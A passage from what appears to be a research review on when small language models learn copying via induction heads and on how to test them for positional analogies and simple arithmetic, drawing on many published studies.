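Under the attention formula, the saving is smaller than that. Doubling the batch size multiplies the number of updates before onset by 0.77, but each update uses twice as many tokens, so the total number of tokens rises by a factor of 1.55. Doubling the context length multiplies the updates by 0.65 and the tokens by 1.31. The number of tokens at onset is proportional to B^0.63 × C^0.38, where B is the batch size and C is the context length. Large-batch runs therefore appear faster when plotted against updates but slower when plotted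 against tokens.

The exponents differ, so the shape of the batch matters as well as its size. An update of 16,384 tokens can be 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens or 128 sequences of 128. The formula gives an attention onset of 48 million tokens for the first and 80 million for the second, so a few long sequences seem better than many short ones. The evidence is indirect, because Aoyama and colleagues varied only one setting at a time in their main series.

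Increasing the batch size also saves fewer updates as batches get larger. Going from 128 to 512 sequences per batch moved the measured onset only from 970 updates to 813, while the number of tokens processed by then more than tripled. Aoyama and colleagues connect this to a critical batch size, beyond which the gradient estimate is already good and extra sequences add little. In that range, the number of updates is a better guide to the onset than the number of tokens.

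*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports similar evidence from Pythia models retrained without the learning signal from a random 95% of the training sequences. Updates continued on schedule, but only about 51 of the usual 1,024 sequences contributed to each. Induction scores still rose noticeably. If the number of tokens had been decisive, cutting it to a twentieth should have limited that rise far more.

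With contexts of 1,024 tokens and a billion tokens of training, Aoyama and colleagues got their lowest final loss from batches of 64 sequences. Models trained with smaller batches began copying after fewer tokens but ended with a higher loss, so the smallest batch isn't necessarily the best choice. For batches of 64, the formulas predict an attention onset at about 114 million tokens and an accuracy onset at about 265 million. Batches of 16 to 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens are a sensible starting point for a budget of 300 to 600 million tokens.

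### A harder test and a much later onset

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that copying emerged at a very different point in training. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, with a context length of 1,024 tokens. Training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply only at about 15 billion.

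Lv and colleagues repeated the run with half and double the batch size, keeping the same initial weights and learning rate. All three models began to copy reasonably well after around 38,000 updates, although they had processed very different numbers of tokens. They concluded that copying depends on the number of updates, not the number of tokens.

The main model used 64 sequences on each of eight GPUs, or 512 per update. For that set-up, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts an accuracy onset after about 1,180 updates, so the two results differ by a factor of about 32. (The figures in Lv and colleagues' paper don't quite agree with each other. At 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 38,000 updates would be about 20 billion tokens, where the surge is said to come at 15 billion. This is a minor problem next to a factor of 32.)

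Much of the difference probably comes from the test. Lv and colleagues joined 50 sequences of random tokens, averaging 18 tokens each, and then repeated the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to produce the remaining six tokens and get all of them right. In the standard test, the model predicts one token at a time, and the match is always 49 places back. In their test, the match can be some 900 places back, and the model could attend to any of 49 other sequences instead.

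Requiring six correct tokens in a row also holds the score down for a long time. Suppose each token is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p⁶:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all six are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 98% | 89% |

A model that copied half of all tokens correctly would look almost unable to copy. Repeated tokens also make copying slightly harder. If the tokens were drawn uniformly from the 32,000-token vocabulary, about one item in six would include a token that also occurs elsewhere in the prompt.

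Lv and colleagues' own results are the best evidence that the two studies dated different things. They also computed Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, which mostly measures copying, and found that it had levelled off by about 4,000 updates, or 1.85 billion tokens. The model could therefore probably do simple copying long before it could pass the long test, and an onset at around 1,000 updates would be consistent with this. Lv and colleagues also found that induction heads formed first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones. The long test may require the later heads, but confirming that would take a separate experiment. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would be the most direct way to settle whether the two studies dated different things.

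The fixed learning rate is a weaker explanation, because Aoyama and colleagues also used a single learning rate, 0.0005, at every batch size, and their onset still came after fewer updates as batches grew. A fixed rate does limit how far the weights can move in one update, and Lv and colleagues found that a higher rate made the surge come earlier. Researchers often raise the rate when they enlarge the batch, which might remove some of the penalty for large batches.

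The range of batch sizes tested explains more. Lv and colleagues compared batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, assuming their other two runs also used eight GPUs. Aoyama and colleagues tested batches from 4 to 512 and found little change at the upper end. Extending their trend between 128 and 512 predicts only about 16% fewer updates at 1,024 sequences than at 256, and a figure as approximate as "around 38,000" could easily hide a difference that small. If so, the claim that only the number of updates matters is roughly right for large batches but wrong for small ones.

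Other differences include the architecture, the text and the learning rate. Lv and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.1, 200 times the rate that Aoyama and colleagues used. This is probably a misprint, because it is extremely high for a transformer trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser. Training choices such as dropout can also move the surge. Randomly switching off 10% of the attention during training brought it forward from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion.

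The long test is a poor choice for a very small budget if batches are large. A run of 600 million tokens with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch has only about 1,140 updates. With 16 sequences per batch, 38,000 updates would take about 620 million tokens, so a model might only just pass. The noisier updates from smaller batches could well delay passing further, and a low score would be weak evidence about whether the model had learned simple copying.

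### How often pairs recur, and how reliably

A model can learn to copy only if copying improves its predictions on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues break this down into two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In symbols, for a text s of |s| tokens in which c(·) counts occurrences,

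frequency = (1/|s|) · Σ_words max(c(word) − 1, 0)

reliability = Σ_pairs max(c(pair) − 1, 0) / Σ_words max(c(word) − 1, 0),

where a pair is two adjacent tokens and each sum runs over distinct words or pairs.

Their example is the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F.

| Repeated token | What followed it the first time | What follows it now | Would copying be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | yes |
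| B | C | E | no |
| E | F | F | yes |
| F | A | nothing; the text ends | no |

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the four are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

To see how much repetition is needed, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and set both quantities by hand. They trained 60 models, one for each combination, with contexts of 64 tokens. Induction heads failed to form when either value was too low. The fitted boundary is

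reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

The reliability has to be about 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. At this boundary, the best head's predicted attention score is one half, so weaker heads can form slightly below it.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Repeated pairs make up 9% of tokens both in a text with frequency 0.1 and reliability 0.9 and in one with the values swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first. This makes sense because a copying rule that is usually right lowers the loss whenever it applies, even if it rarely applies, while a rule that is wrong nine times in ten helps little.

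The boundary shouldn't be used to screen ordinary text. In contexts of 64 tokens, CC-100, the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, has a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07, while the formula would require about 0.30. Yet models trained on it at that context length did form induction heads, as the second table above shows. The artificial text spread its repetition evenly over words and sequences, while real repetition comes in clusters. A name in a news story or a line of code may recur very reliably even if the average is low, and this may be enough for induction heads to form.

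Very short contexts more clearly hinder copying. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed no induction heads, probably because they had almost nothing to copy. More than 95% of the 16-token stretches in their text contained no repeated pair of tokens. With 32-token contexts, the heads were weak at best.

Aoyama and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of repetition from that of context length by keeping contexts at 64 tokens and choosing which stretches of text to include. No induction heads formed when only 30% of stretches had a repeated pair. Above that, more repetition made the attention score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. They conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when the rise begins, while repetition affects how steep it is. The comparison included only seven models, so it could have missed a moderate effect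 on onset time. The correlation between repetition and onset time was −0.64, meaning that models trained with more repetition tended to have an earlier onset.

### When a longer context delays copying

In the formula, a longer context reduces the number of updates needed. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite. They trained small transformers on associative recall, where the model reads a list of pairs and then one of the first members again. After "fox lid, pea oak, fox", the right answer is "lid". The time before the model began to succeed followed

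time ≈ 0.55 × V^0.79 × P^2.25,

where V is the number of different tokens and P is the number of pairs. Doubling the length of the list made the wait almost five times as long, and doubling the vocabulary made it about 1.7 times as long.

A simpler model that they could analyse mathematically suggests why. At the start of training, attention is spread evenly, so in a sequence of T tokens the one that matters gets a weight of only 1/T. The model has to learn what to do with that token from a very faint signal, and it has little reason to attend to it more until it has learned this. Once it has made some progress, each half of the solution helps the other and the loss falls quickly. The time needed to leave the initial plateau is about

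(√d · T / 2) · ln(ε √d · T),

where d is the dimension of the token vectors and ε is the fraction by which the loss has fallen. This also offers an explanation for why copying appears suddenly, although the model is much simpler than a real transformer.

The two results are compatible because a longer context affects the two tasks differently. In ordinary language modelling, the model predicts the next token at every position, so a longer sequence provides more training signal per update. It also contains more repeated pairs. In associative recall, the model answers only one question per sequence, so a longer list only makes the right token harder to find.

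Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this difficulty eventually outweighs the other benefits of longer contexts in language modelling too, once those benefits level off. There are hints of this in their results. With batches of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the measured onset only from about 3,200 updates to 2,900, whereas the formula predicts a fall of about a third. In a series with batches of 128, the onset seemed to move later again at the longest contexts. They call this explanation only plausible. There is little reason to go beyond 1,024 tokens in a small run, since 2,048-token contexts used nearly twice as many training tokens to reach the onset.

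### Choosing the text

Texts differ considerably in how much they reward copying. Aoyama and colleagues measured four public collections with the GPT-2 tokeniser:

| Collection | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb (web) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma (mixed) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
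| The Pile (mixed) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

At 1,024 tokens, repeats in the Pile are nearly four times as reliable as those in CC-100. A tokeniser with a smaller vocabulary generally increases repetition as well, because it splits more words into pieces that recur together. These measurements can't show whether the Pile's more reliable repeats lead to an earlier onset. The only models in the formula trained on the Pile are the Pythia models, which also had the largest batches, so any effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of batch size.

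Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training sequence had contributed to the formation of an induction head, then retrained the models with up to 10% of the sequences changed. Removing the most influential sequences delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating those sequences made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating randomly chosen sequences had a negligible effect.

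The influential sequences were full of repetition: XML tags, LaTeX, program code, database records and even meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence. This supports the idea that clusters of reliable repetition matter more than the average. It also suggests that repetition can move the onset, although Aoyama and colleagues did not detect this in their small comparison. The models in both conditions eventually reached similar scores, so the main risk of removing all such text from a run of a few hundred million tokens is that training ends before copying appears.

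Deliberately adding repetition to the training text can make copying appear earlier. Chen and colleagues generated synthetic text from the patterns they had found and sped up the formation of induction heads at every size they tried. In associative recall, Zucchet and colleagues made the onset up to four times earlier by repeating the relevant item within a sequence, and up to twice as early by using some items more often across sequences. With too much repetition, models could learn to choose the most frequent answer, which often works when the queried item appears several times in the list. Models that learned this shortcut did worse on lists without repeats.

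Stronger induction heads may not make the model more useful, either. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a run of 20 random tokens, repeated once. Induction-head activity rose, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage in models trained only on natural text, which suggests that those models depended more on a few heads. The exercises are also almost identical to the standard copying test, so the onset of copying in a model trained on them can't be compared with the onset in a model that had to learn copying from ordinary text.

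Simplified text is a less drastic alternative. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from them to write fluent, mostly consistent stories. Such stories repeat names and simple phrases, which should encourage copying, and the small vocabulary should also help if the associative recall result carries over. But Eldan and Li graded story quality and did not test literal copying.

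Some of their examples look like copying or its absence. In one prompt, Alice and Jack meet a girl who says her name is Jane and asks for theirs. A four-layer model with 33 million parameters continued with "I'm Alice and this is Jack". A one-layer model with 21 million parameters had Jack introduce himself as Jane, using a name from the context in the wrong place. The one-layer model failed every prompt that required keeping track of context, though it got some facts right. This fits with induction heads usually needing two layers, but keeping track of characters takes more than an induction head, and a handful of prompts can't show when copying began.

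Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, instead simplified existing text by keeping only passages made up almost entirely of about 21,000 words found in speech to children. They trained 36 models with 1 to 165 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens of either simplified or ordinary text. Simplified text improved performance on tasks given without examples. A 165-million-parameter model trained on 22 billion simplified tokens averaged 64% on simplified versions of eight tasks, compared with 62% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

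Examples in the prompt brought no such benefit. On seven of the tasks, the same model scored 62% with no examples and 54% with four, while a 100-million-parameter model stayed at about 56%. Muckatira and colleagues tested few-shot performance only in these two larger models and did not report a copying test. The models may therefore have been able to copy but not to infer a task from examples.

The smaller runs would also be a poor template for a tight budget because they used batches of 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. For these settings, the formulas predict an attention onset at about 710 million tokens and an accuracy onset at about 945 million. The batches are larger than any used to fit the formulas, and the shrinking benefit of large batches suggests that the real onset could be later. A full run of 2.1 billion tokens would probably include it, but one stopped at 600 million would not.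 Training on the same simplified text with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens should bring the onset within the first 200 million tokens.

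## Testing for positional analogies

A model that copies perfectly can still fail a positional analogy such as "cat dog cat, sun moon", where the answer is "sun". The two groups share no words, so the model can use the first group only for the position of the repeated word.

The standard patterns are ABA ("cat dog cat") and ABB ("cat dog dog"). *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traces the task to a 1999 experiment on rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The researchers gave Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, two complete groups of random tokens and the first two tokens of a third. It completed the third group correctly 95% of the time.

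In a positional analogy, the answer is always in the prompt, and the model can find it the same way whatever the words are. Word analogies such as "man, king, woman", with the answer "queen", look similar, but they test what the model has stored in its weights, because "queen" is not in the prompt.

### Wrong strategies that score well

In the table below, the words before the comma are the example and the words after it are the query.

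| Strategy | cat dog cat, sun moon (answer: sun) | cat dog dog, sun moon (answer: moon) | cat dog cat, cat moon (answer: cat) | cat runs cat, bird sings (answer: bird) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last word | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Repeat the word before the last | right | wrong | right | right |
| Repeat the word that ended the example | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Pick the query word of the same kind as the word that ended the example | no preference | no preference | no preference | right |

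A model that repeats the last word would score 100% on a test of only ABB items. With equal numbers of ABA and ABB items, that model scores 50%, and so does one that picks at random between the two query words. The baseline is therefore 50%, even if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

If the example and the query share a word, a model can succeed by copying the nearest example. It can also succeed from each word's usual role if nouns fill one position and verbs the other. For instance, it can complete "cat runs cat, bird sings" with "bird" by choosing a noun, because the example ended in one. The words in an item should therefore all be different and equally natural in either position.

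The best control is a pair of prompts that differ only in the order of the example's first two words:

- cat dog cat, sun moon (answer: sun)
- dog cat cat, sun moon (answer: moon)

Both prompts contain the same words and the same query, and both examples end in "cat". Yang, Campbell and colleagues likewise compared prompts whose examples ended in the same token but followed different rules. If a pair of prompts counts as correct only when both answers are right, a model with a fixed habit scores zero, and one that guesses at random between the two query words scores 25%.

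A small model may respond to the pattern before it gets any pairs right. A continuous score can pick this up:

d = ln [P(sun) / P(moon)] after the ABA example − ln [P(sun) / P(moon)] after the ABB example.

Suppose the model gives "sun" 10% and "moon" 40% after the ABA example, then 5% and 60% after the ABB example. It prefers "moon" both times, so it has the same accuracy as a model that always repeats the last word. But d = −1.39 − (−2.48) = 1.10, so the order of the example did affect the prediction. If the model's preference for the last word were the same after both examples, it would cancel out and d would be 0.

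This score still has one weakness, because "dog cat cat" contains an immediate repeat and a model might have learned only that texts with immediate repeats tend to have more of them. Longer patterns such as ABCA and ABCB avoid this problem because neither repeats a word immediately.

The number of examples in the prompt also affects accuracy. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the heads that handle abstract rules in three families of models and found that they already worked while accuracy was still low. With one example, accuracy was 17%, but patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. Testing with one, two, five and ten examples would show whether a model fails at the task or only needs more evidence of the rule.

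### Word analogies without word order

*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, NeurIPS 2024) showed that a model can complete word analogies without information about word order. It used a continuous bag of words, an older kind of language model that predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the other words in the sentence. This model has no attention, and shuffling the other words doesn't change its prediction.

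Their prompts listed countries with their capitals and ended with a new country. The new country is itself in the prompt, and its capital often appeared beside it in training, so the right capital gets a high score. The examples contribute little and can even get in the way. For sentences of S words that each contain one of K country-capital pairs, with a very large stock of other words, the model answers correctly after ℓ examples if and only if

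2ℓ + 1 < K(S − 1)² / (S − 2)².

With 10 pairs and sentences of 8 words, the right side is 13.6, so the model succeeds with up to six examples and fails with seven. The proof assumes a squared loss. With the usual loss, accuracy was zero when every sentence contained exactly one pair, but at least 99% when half the sentences contained no pairs.

Examples do help when a country could be paired with either its capital or its currency. Capitals appear alongside other capitals in the training data, so a prompt that contains several makes another capital more likely. Wibisono and Wang point out that this doesn't show that transformers solve word analogies by co-occurrence. But it does mean that a very small model could pass such a test without having learned anything about position.

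Completing a pattern such as ABCA depends on which word came first. A one-layer model without positional information can't determine this, because it receives the same input for "sun moon star" as for "moon sun star". In experiments with 20 tokens, such a model got 30% right, while one with positional information got 100%. A five-layer model without explicit positions reached 89%, because each token in a transformer attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and later layers can partly work out the order from that.

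However, positional information was not enough. Every model scored zero when the test sequences began with tokens that had never come first in training. The models had generalised to new combinations of tokens but not to tokens in unfamiliar positions.

Telling two patterns apart was harder than completing one. On a mixture of ABCA and ABCB, the best one-layer models scored about 50% on each, consistent with guessing, while five-layer models reached 97% and 98%. Wibisono and Wang connect this to induction heads, which normally need two layers. They did not test two-layer models on this task, so the minimum depth it requires is uncertain.

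The training patterns mattered at least as much as depth. Models trained only on ABA groups completed every ABB prompt as if it were ABA, however many examples the prompt contained. Inserting a single irrelevant token at random into the training sequences also reduced accuracy to zero for models with learned positions. Inserting three irrelevant tokens together, but never inside a group, did little harm. Ordinary text often puts other words between the parts of a pattern, so models may learn this skill poorly from it, even when it contains plenty of repetition.

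### Models trained on nothing but the task

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked what makes a network learn the rule rather than a shortcut. They trained transformers from scratch on five-token ABA and ABB prompts, such as "cat dog cat sun moon", with no ordinary text. Most of the models had 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

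High accuracy alone would not distinguish the rule from a shortcut, so Li and Webb changed the model's internal activity. The third token is where the rule becomes clear. They averaged the model's internal vector at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Then, on a new ABA prompt, they replaced the vector z at every layer with

z − (ABA average) + (ABB average),

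and left the tokens alone. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should change from "sun" to "moon". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer becomes exactly what the opposite rule requires.

| What varied | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% |
| | 100 | 5% |
| | 500 or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
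| | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role | none | 98% |
| | all | near 0% |

In the experiments that varied vocabulary size and number of rules, Li and Webb measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%. The models with 50 or 100 tokens could therefore already do the task, but apparently without representing the rule in this way. They probably used simpler token statistics. With 50 tokens there are only about 11 million possible prompts, and the 2 million used in training covered almost a fifth of them.

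The comparison of two rules with ten also changed the length of the patterns, from the usual three tokens to five (such as ABABA and ABCCC). The longer patterns may have pushed the models towards a general solution whatever the number of rules.

The effect of fixed roles is easier to interpret. When half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, the third token's identity was enough to identify the rule. The models still scored near the maximum on new prompts of the same kind. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that every A token appeared as B and vice versa. Models with 100 tokens failed this test, but models with much larger vocabularies passed it even when every token's role had been fixed in training.

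Many English words have usual places, which favours the shortcut, but English also has a large vocabulary, which favours the rule. These experiments can't show which matters more in ordinary text. They do suggest a way to test a text-trained model, by comparing its score on words in their usual places with its score on the same words in unusual places.

Li and Webb found that a two-layer transformer with 0.53 million parameters could also learn the rule when trained on the 50-token vocabulary. Its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy converged, compared with 0% for the 86-million-parameter model. The larger model reached high accuracy much sooner, but its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many updates. They suggest that the small model learned the rule directly because it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

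Attention was also unnecessary. A plain multilayer perceptron, which processes the whole prompt at once without attention heads, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with 10,000 tokens. It reached its top accuracy after about 40,000 updates, twice as many as the transformer needed. But this network received each token in its own fixed slot, so it never had to find the example in a longer text, which a language model also has to do.

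The transformer was trained for 20,000 updates of 24 prompts each, which is fewer than 3 million tokens in total, or about 1% of a 300-million-token budget. However, learning the rule helped on every prompt, whereas in ordinary text it helps only occasionally, and a model can lower its loss in many easier ways first. The result shows that a very small network can represent the rule, but not that such a network will learn it from web pages or stories.

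Models may also differ in how they solve the task. In Llama3-70B, Yang, Campbell and colleagues traced the task to three kinds of attention head. The first marks each token with its role in the pattern, the second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the token that holds that role in the query. Li and Webb's transformers developed heads of the first kind but applied the rule in a different way.

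### Models trained on text

Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about text-trained models of the right size in *Illusion or Algorithm?*. They showed Pythia models several lists of random words, each followed by an arrow and the word from a fixed position in that list. The model then had to pick the word from the same position in a new list. The table gives accuracy on four-word lists and on literal copying of a ten-token sequence.

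| Parameters | First word | Second word | Third word | Last word | Literal copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 70 million | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 160 million | 21% | 3% | 2% | 16% | 52% |
| 410 million | 62% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 99% |
| 12 billion | 78% | 22% | 30% | 90% | almost 100% |

These models were fully trained on about 300 billion tokens, at least 500 times as many as a very small model is trained on. Even so, the 160-million-parameter model averaged 11% across the four places. Picking a word from the new list at random would have scored 25%, so the model must often have produced something that was not in the list.

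High scores on the first and last words may overstate what the larger models learned. The last word always comes just before the arrow, so a model can find it at a fixed distance, and the first word comes just after a separator. The middle words are harder to find this way, and even the 12-billion-parameter model scored close to chance on them. The average over all positions is more informative than the score for the first or last word.

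The smallest models barely managed literal copying, so their scores of zero on the positional test may reflect trouble retrieving any token from the prompt. A positional test therefore needs a copying test beside it. Niu and colleagues also found that models copied common tokens more reliably than rare ones, so both tests should use the same common words.

Models of this size are also unreliable at a related task, choosing a name by its role in a sentence. For example, if John and Mary go out and John gives something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that training runs of a 124-million-parameter model often fail to develop this ability, although repetition emerges early even in smaller models.

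### Copying the nearest example or combining definitions

An example that resembles the query can lead a model to the wrong answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with made-up words. A prompt might define "big" by the ending -or and "small" by -il, and "one" by -um and "many" by -nak. It shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete the fourth, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

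This is harder than ABA because the model has to combine two definitions. It has the same advantage as a good positional test, though, since copying and using the structure lead to different answers. If p_c is the probability of the copied form and p_r that of the right form, the copying score is

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r).

Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.70, eight scored 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B, one of the copiers, scored 0.80 and ranked the right form first among the four possible combinations on only 7% of prompts, where chance is 25%. Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, scored 0.09 and ranked the right form first on 86%. Size alone clearly does not explain the difference, and the amount and kind of training text probably contribute to it.

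Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so 7% indicates that the model consistently prefers a wrong answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues replaced the output of the 16 most induction-like heads in a partly trained Pythia-1.4B with their output on other prompts. Accuracy on the next ending rose from 2% to 36%, while the same treatment of random heads changed almost nothing. Copying was therefore hiding some ability to use the definitions, but even with these heads' output replaced, the model wrote the complete form correctly on only 7% of prompts.

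They also followed OLMo-2-7B through training. At each checkpoint, they blocked attention from the answer position to the ending in the closest example, then to "many", the word in the question that called for a different ending. They measured how much each change moved ln(p_r / p_c). Early in training, blocking attention to the example's ending had the larger effect. Blocking attention to the word in the question began to have the larger effect between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy didn't pass 25% until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a fresh set of prompts. The model began writing the right form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion tokens.

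Those token counts depend heavily on the format. When symbols and short codes replaced the made-up words and endings, accuracy passed chance at 143 billion tokens, a tenth of the original figure. Even copying the new stem "wug" took 11 billion tokens in the original version. A very small model might manage an easier version sooner, but this test seems far too difficult for a training run of a few hundred million tokens.

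Models improve quickly when trained directly on this task. Yang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on prompts of this kind, and accuracy rose above chance after 10 or 20 updates of 32 prompts each. They also continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on text that included 3% synthetic documents, which defined endings and then asked about them. After 50 million tokens, its copying score had fallen from 0.82 to near zero, and it wrote the right form on 56% of prompts. What larger models learned from similar training stayed close to the format they had practised and did not reliably improve their performance on other tasks that require combining rules.

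### Keeping track of the order of mention

A model could fail a positional analogy because it has no usable record of what came first and second. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tests for this record using short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou compared a model's internal vector after a question about Alice with its vector after a question about Bob, then swapped the order of the facts and compared again. The change from Alice to Bob should point in the same direction both times if the vector identifies the person, and should reverse if it identifies the place in the list.

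It reversed in all 14 models tested this way. Zhou then averaged the change between the first and second facts over many lists and added this average to a model's vector for a question about the first fact of a new list. Across all such changes in lists of four facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended place 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random changes of equal size almost never worked. The models therefore use order of mention to find a fact, though to very different degrees.

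At 5 billion tokens, the two directions in OLMo-2-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical, so the model was still organising the questions by name. By 42 billion tokens the similarity was −0.61, although the model answered only about half the questions correctly. The internal record of order seems to have come before reliable answers. Both token counts are well above what a very small model is trained on, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on different text is only a rough guide to when a small one would make the same change.

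### What to expect from a few hundred million tokens

A very small model trained on ordinary text can learn literal copying within this budget if its batches are small. It may also complete some familiar word analogies from co-occurrence, but it will probably not pass a balanced ABA/ABB test with unrelated words. The best evidence for this is Pythia-160M's poor performance after 300 billion tokens, because it comes from a text-trained model in the right size range.

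The heads involved also support this conclusion, though more weakly. In Llama3-70B, the heads that predict the next role correlated strongly with function-vector heads (0.82), whose output encodes the task, but hardly at all with ordinary induction heads (0.13). Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads appear in Pythia after more than 30 billion tokens of training. If small models need similar heads, learning to copy early would not be enough for them to solve positional analogies. But this is far from certain, because Li and Webb's small transformers solved the task in a different way.

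None of these studies reports a balanced ABA/ABB test on models of 1 to 300 million parameters during their first few hundred million tokens of ordinary text. Pythia's public checkpoints wouldn't be enough for this test, because Pythia's training batches were so large that even copying is predicted to begin only at about 860 million tokens. Someone would have to train new models with small batches and test them on copying and on paired ABA/ABB items at the same checkpoints.

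If the model fails, a second run with a small share of ABA and ABB sequences mixed into the text would help explain why. Li and Webb's transformer needed fewer than 3 million tokens of pure practice, so 1 to 3% is a reasonable share to try first, although learning may be slower when most of the text is about something else. The test items should use words absent from the added sequences. If the second model passes, the first was large enough but did not learn the rule from ordinary text in time. If both fail, the cause could still be the model's size, the training settings or too little practice.

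## Testing for simple arithmetic

Training text matters even more for arithmetic than for copying, because a model has to get the answer to a sum from its weights. Researchers have tested models trained on ordinary text, on text mixed with sums, and on sums alone. A high score from a model trained only on sums is no reason to expect a high score from a model trained on web pages.

### Ordinary text, mixed text and sums alone

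No one seems to have published a test of addition in a text-only model during its first billion tokens of training. The closest direct measurement is in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), which tested ByT5, a family of models that read text byte by byte, before training them on arithmetic. Each prompt contained ten solved sums and one unsolved one. Across 1,000 problems, the 300-million-parameter model got 1.5% of one-digit sums and 0.4% of two-digit sums right. The 3.7-billion-parameter model got none of the one-digit sums right. Answering 9 to every one-digit sum would have scored about 10%, so these models were probably not treating the prompt as a sum. ByT5 learned by filling gaps in text instead of continuing it, which may have made the format unfamiliar, so the scores are weak evidence about an ordinary language model's ability to add.

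The arithmetic tests in *Pythia* (2023) begin at update 13,000, or about 27 billion tokens, which is too late to show when the ability first appears. They measure how much more accurately the models multiply common numbers than rare ones. With four examples in the prompt, this gap grew from 13 to 76 percentage points over the rest of training in the 12-billion-parameter model, but only from 3 to 9 points in the 160-million-parameter model. The small model probably got few products right with any numbers, which would leave little room for a gap.

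Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, had already found this pattern in other models trained on the Pile. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth. The models may have memorised sums that involve common numbers or learned better vectors for those numbers, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Anyone testing a small model can count how often each test number occurs in its training text, which is quick for a few hundred million tokens, and report accuracy for common and rare numbers separately.

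A model may also learn some properties of numbers well before it can add. A number's vector can contain a component that repeats every 10 numbers, which encodes the last digit, or every 2, which encodes whether the number is odd or even. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that such components strengthen smoothly from the start of training on text, much as networks trained on modular addition make hidden progress before they succeed. A text-only model that fails every sum could therefore still have learned part of what it needs to add.

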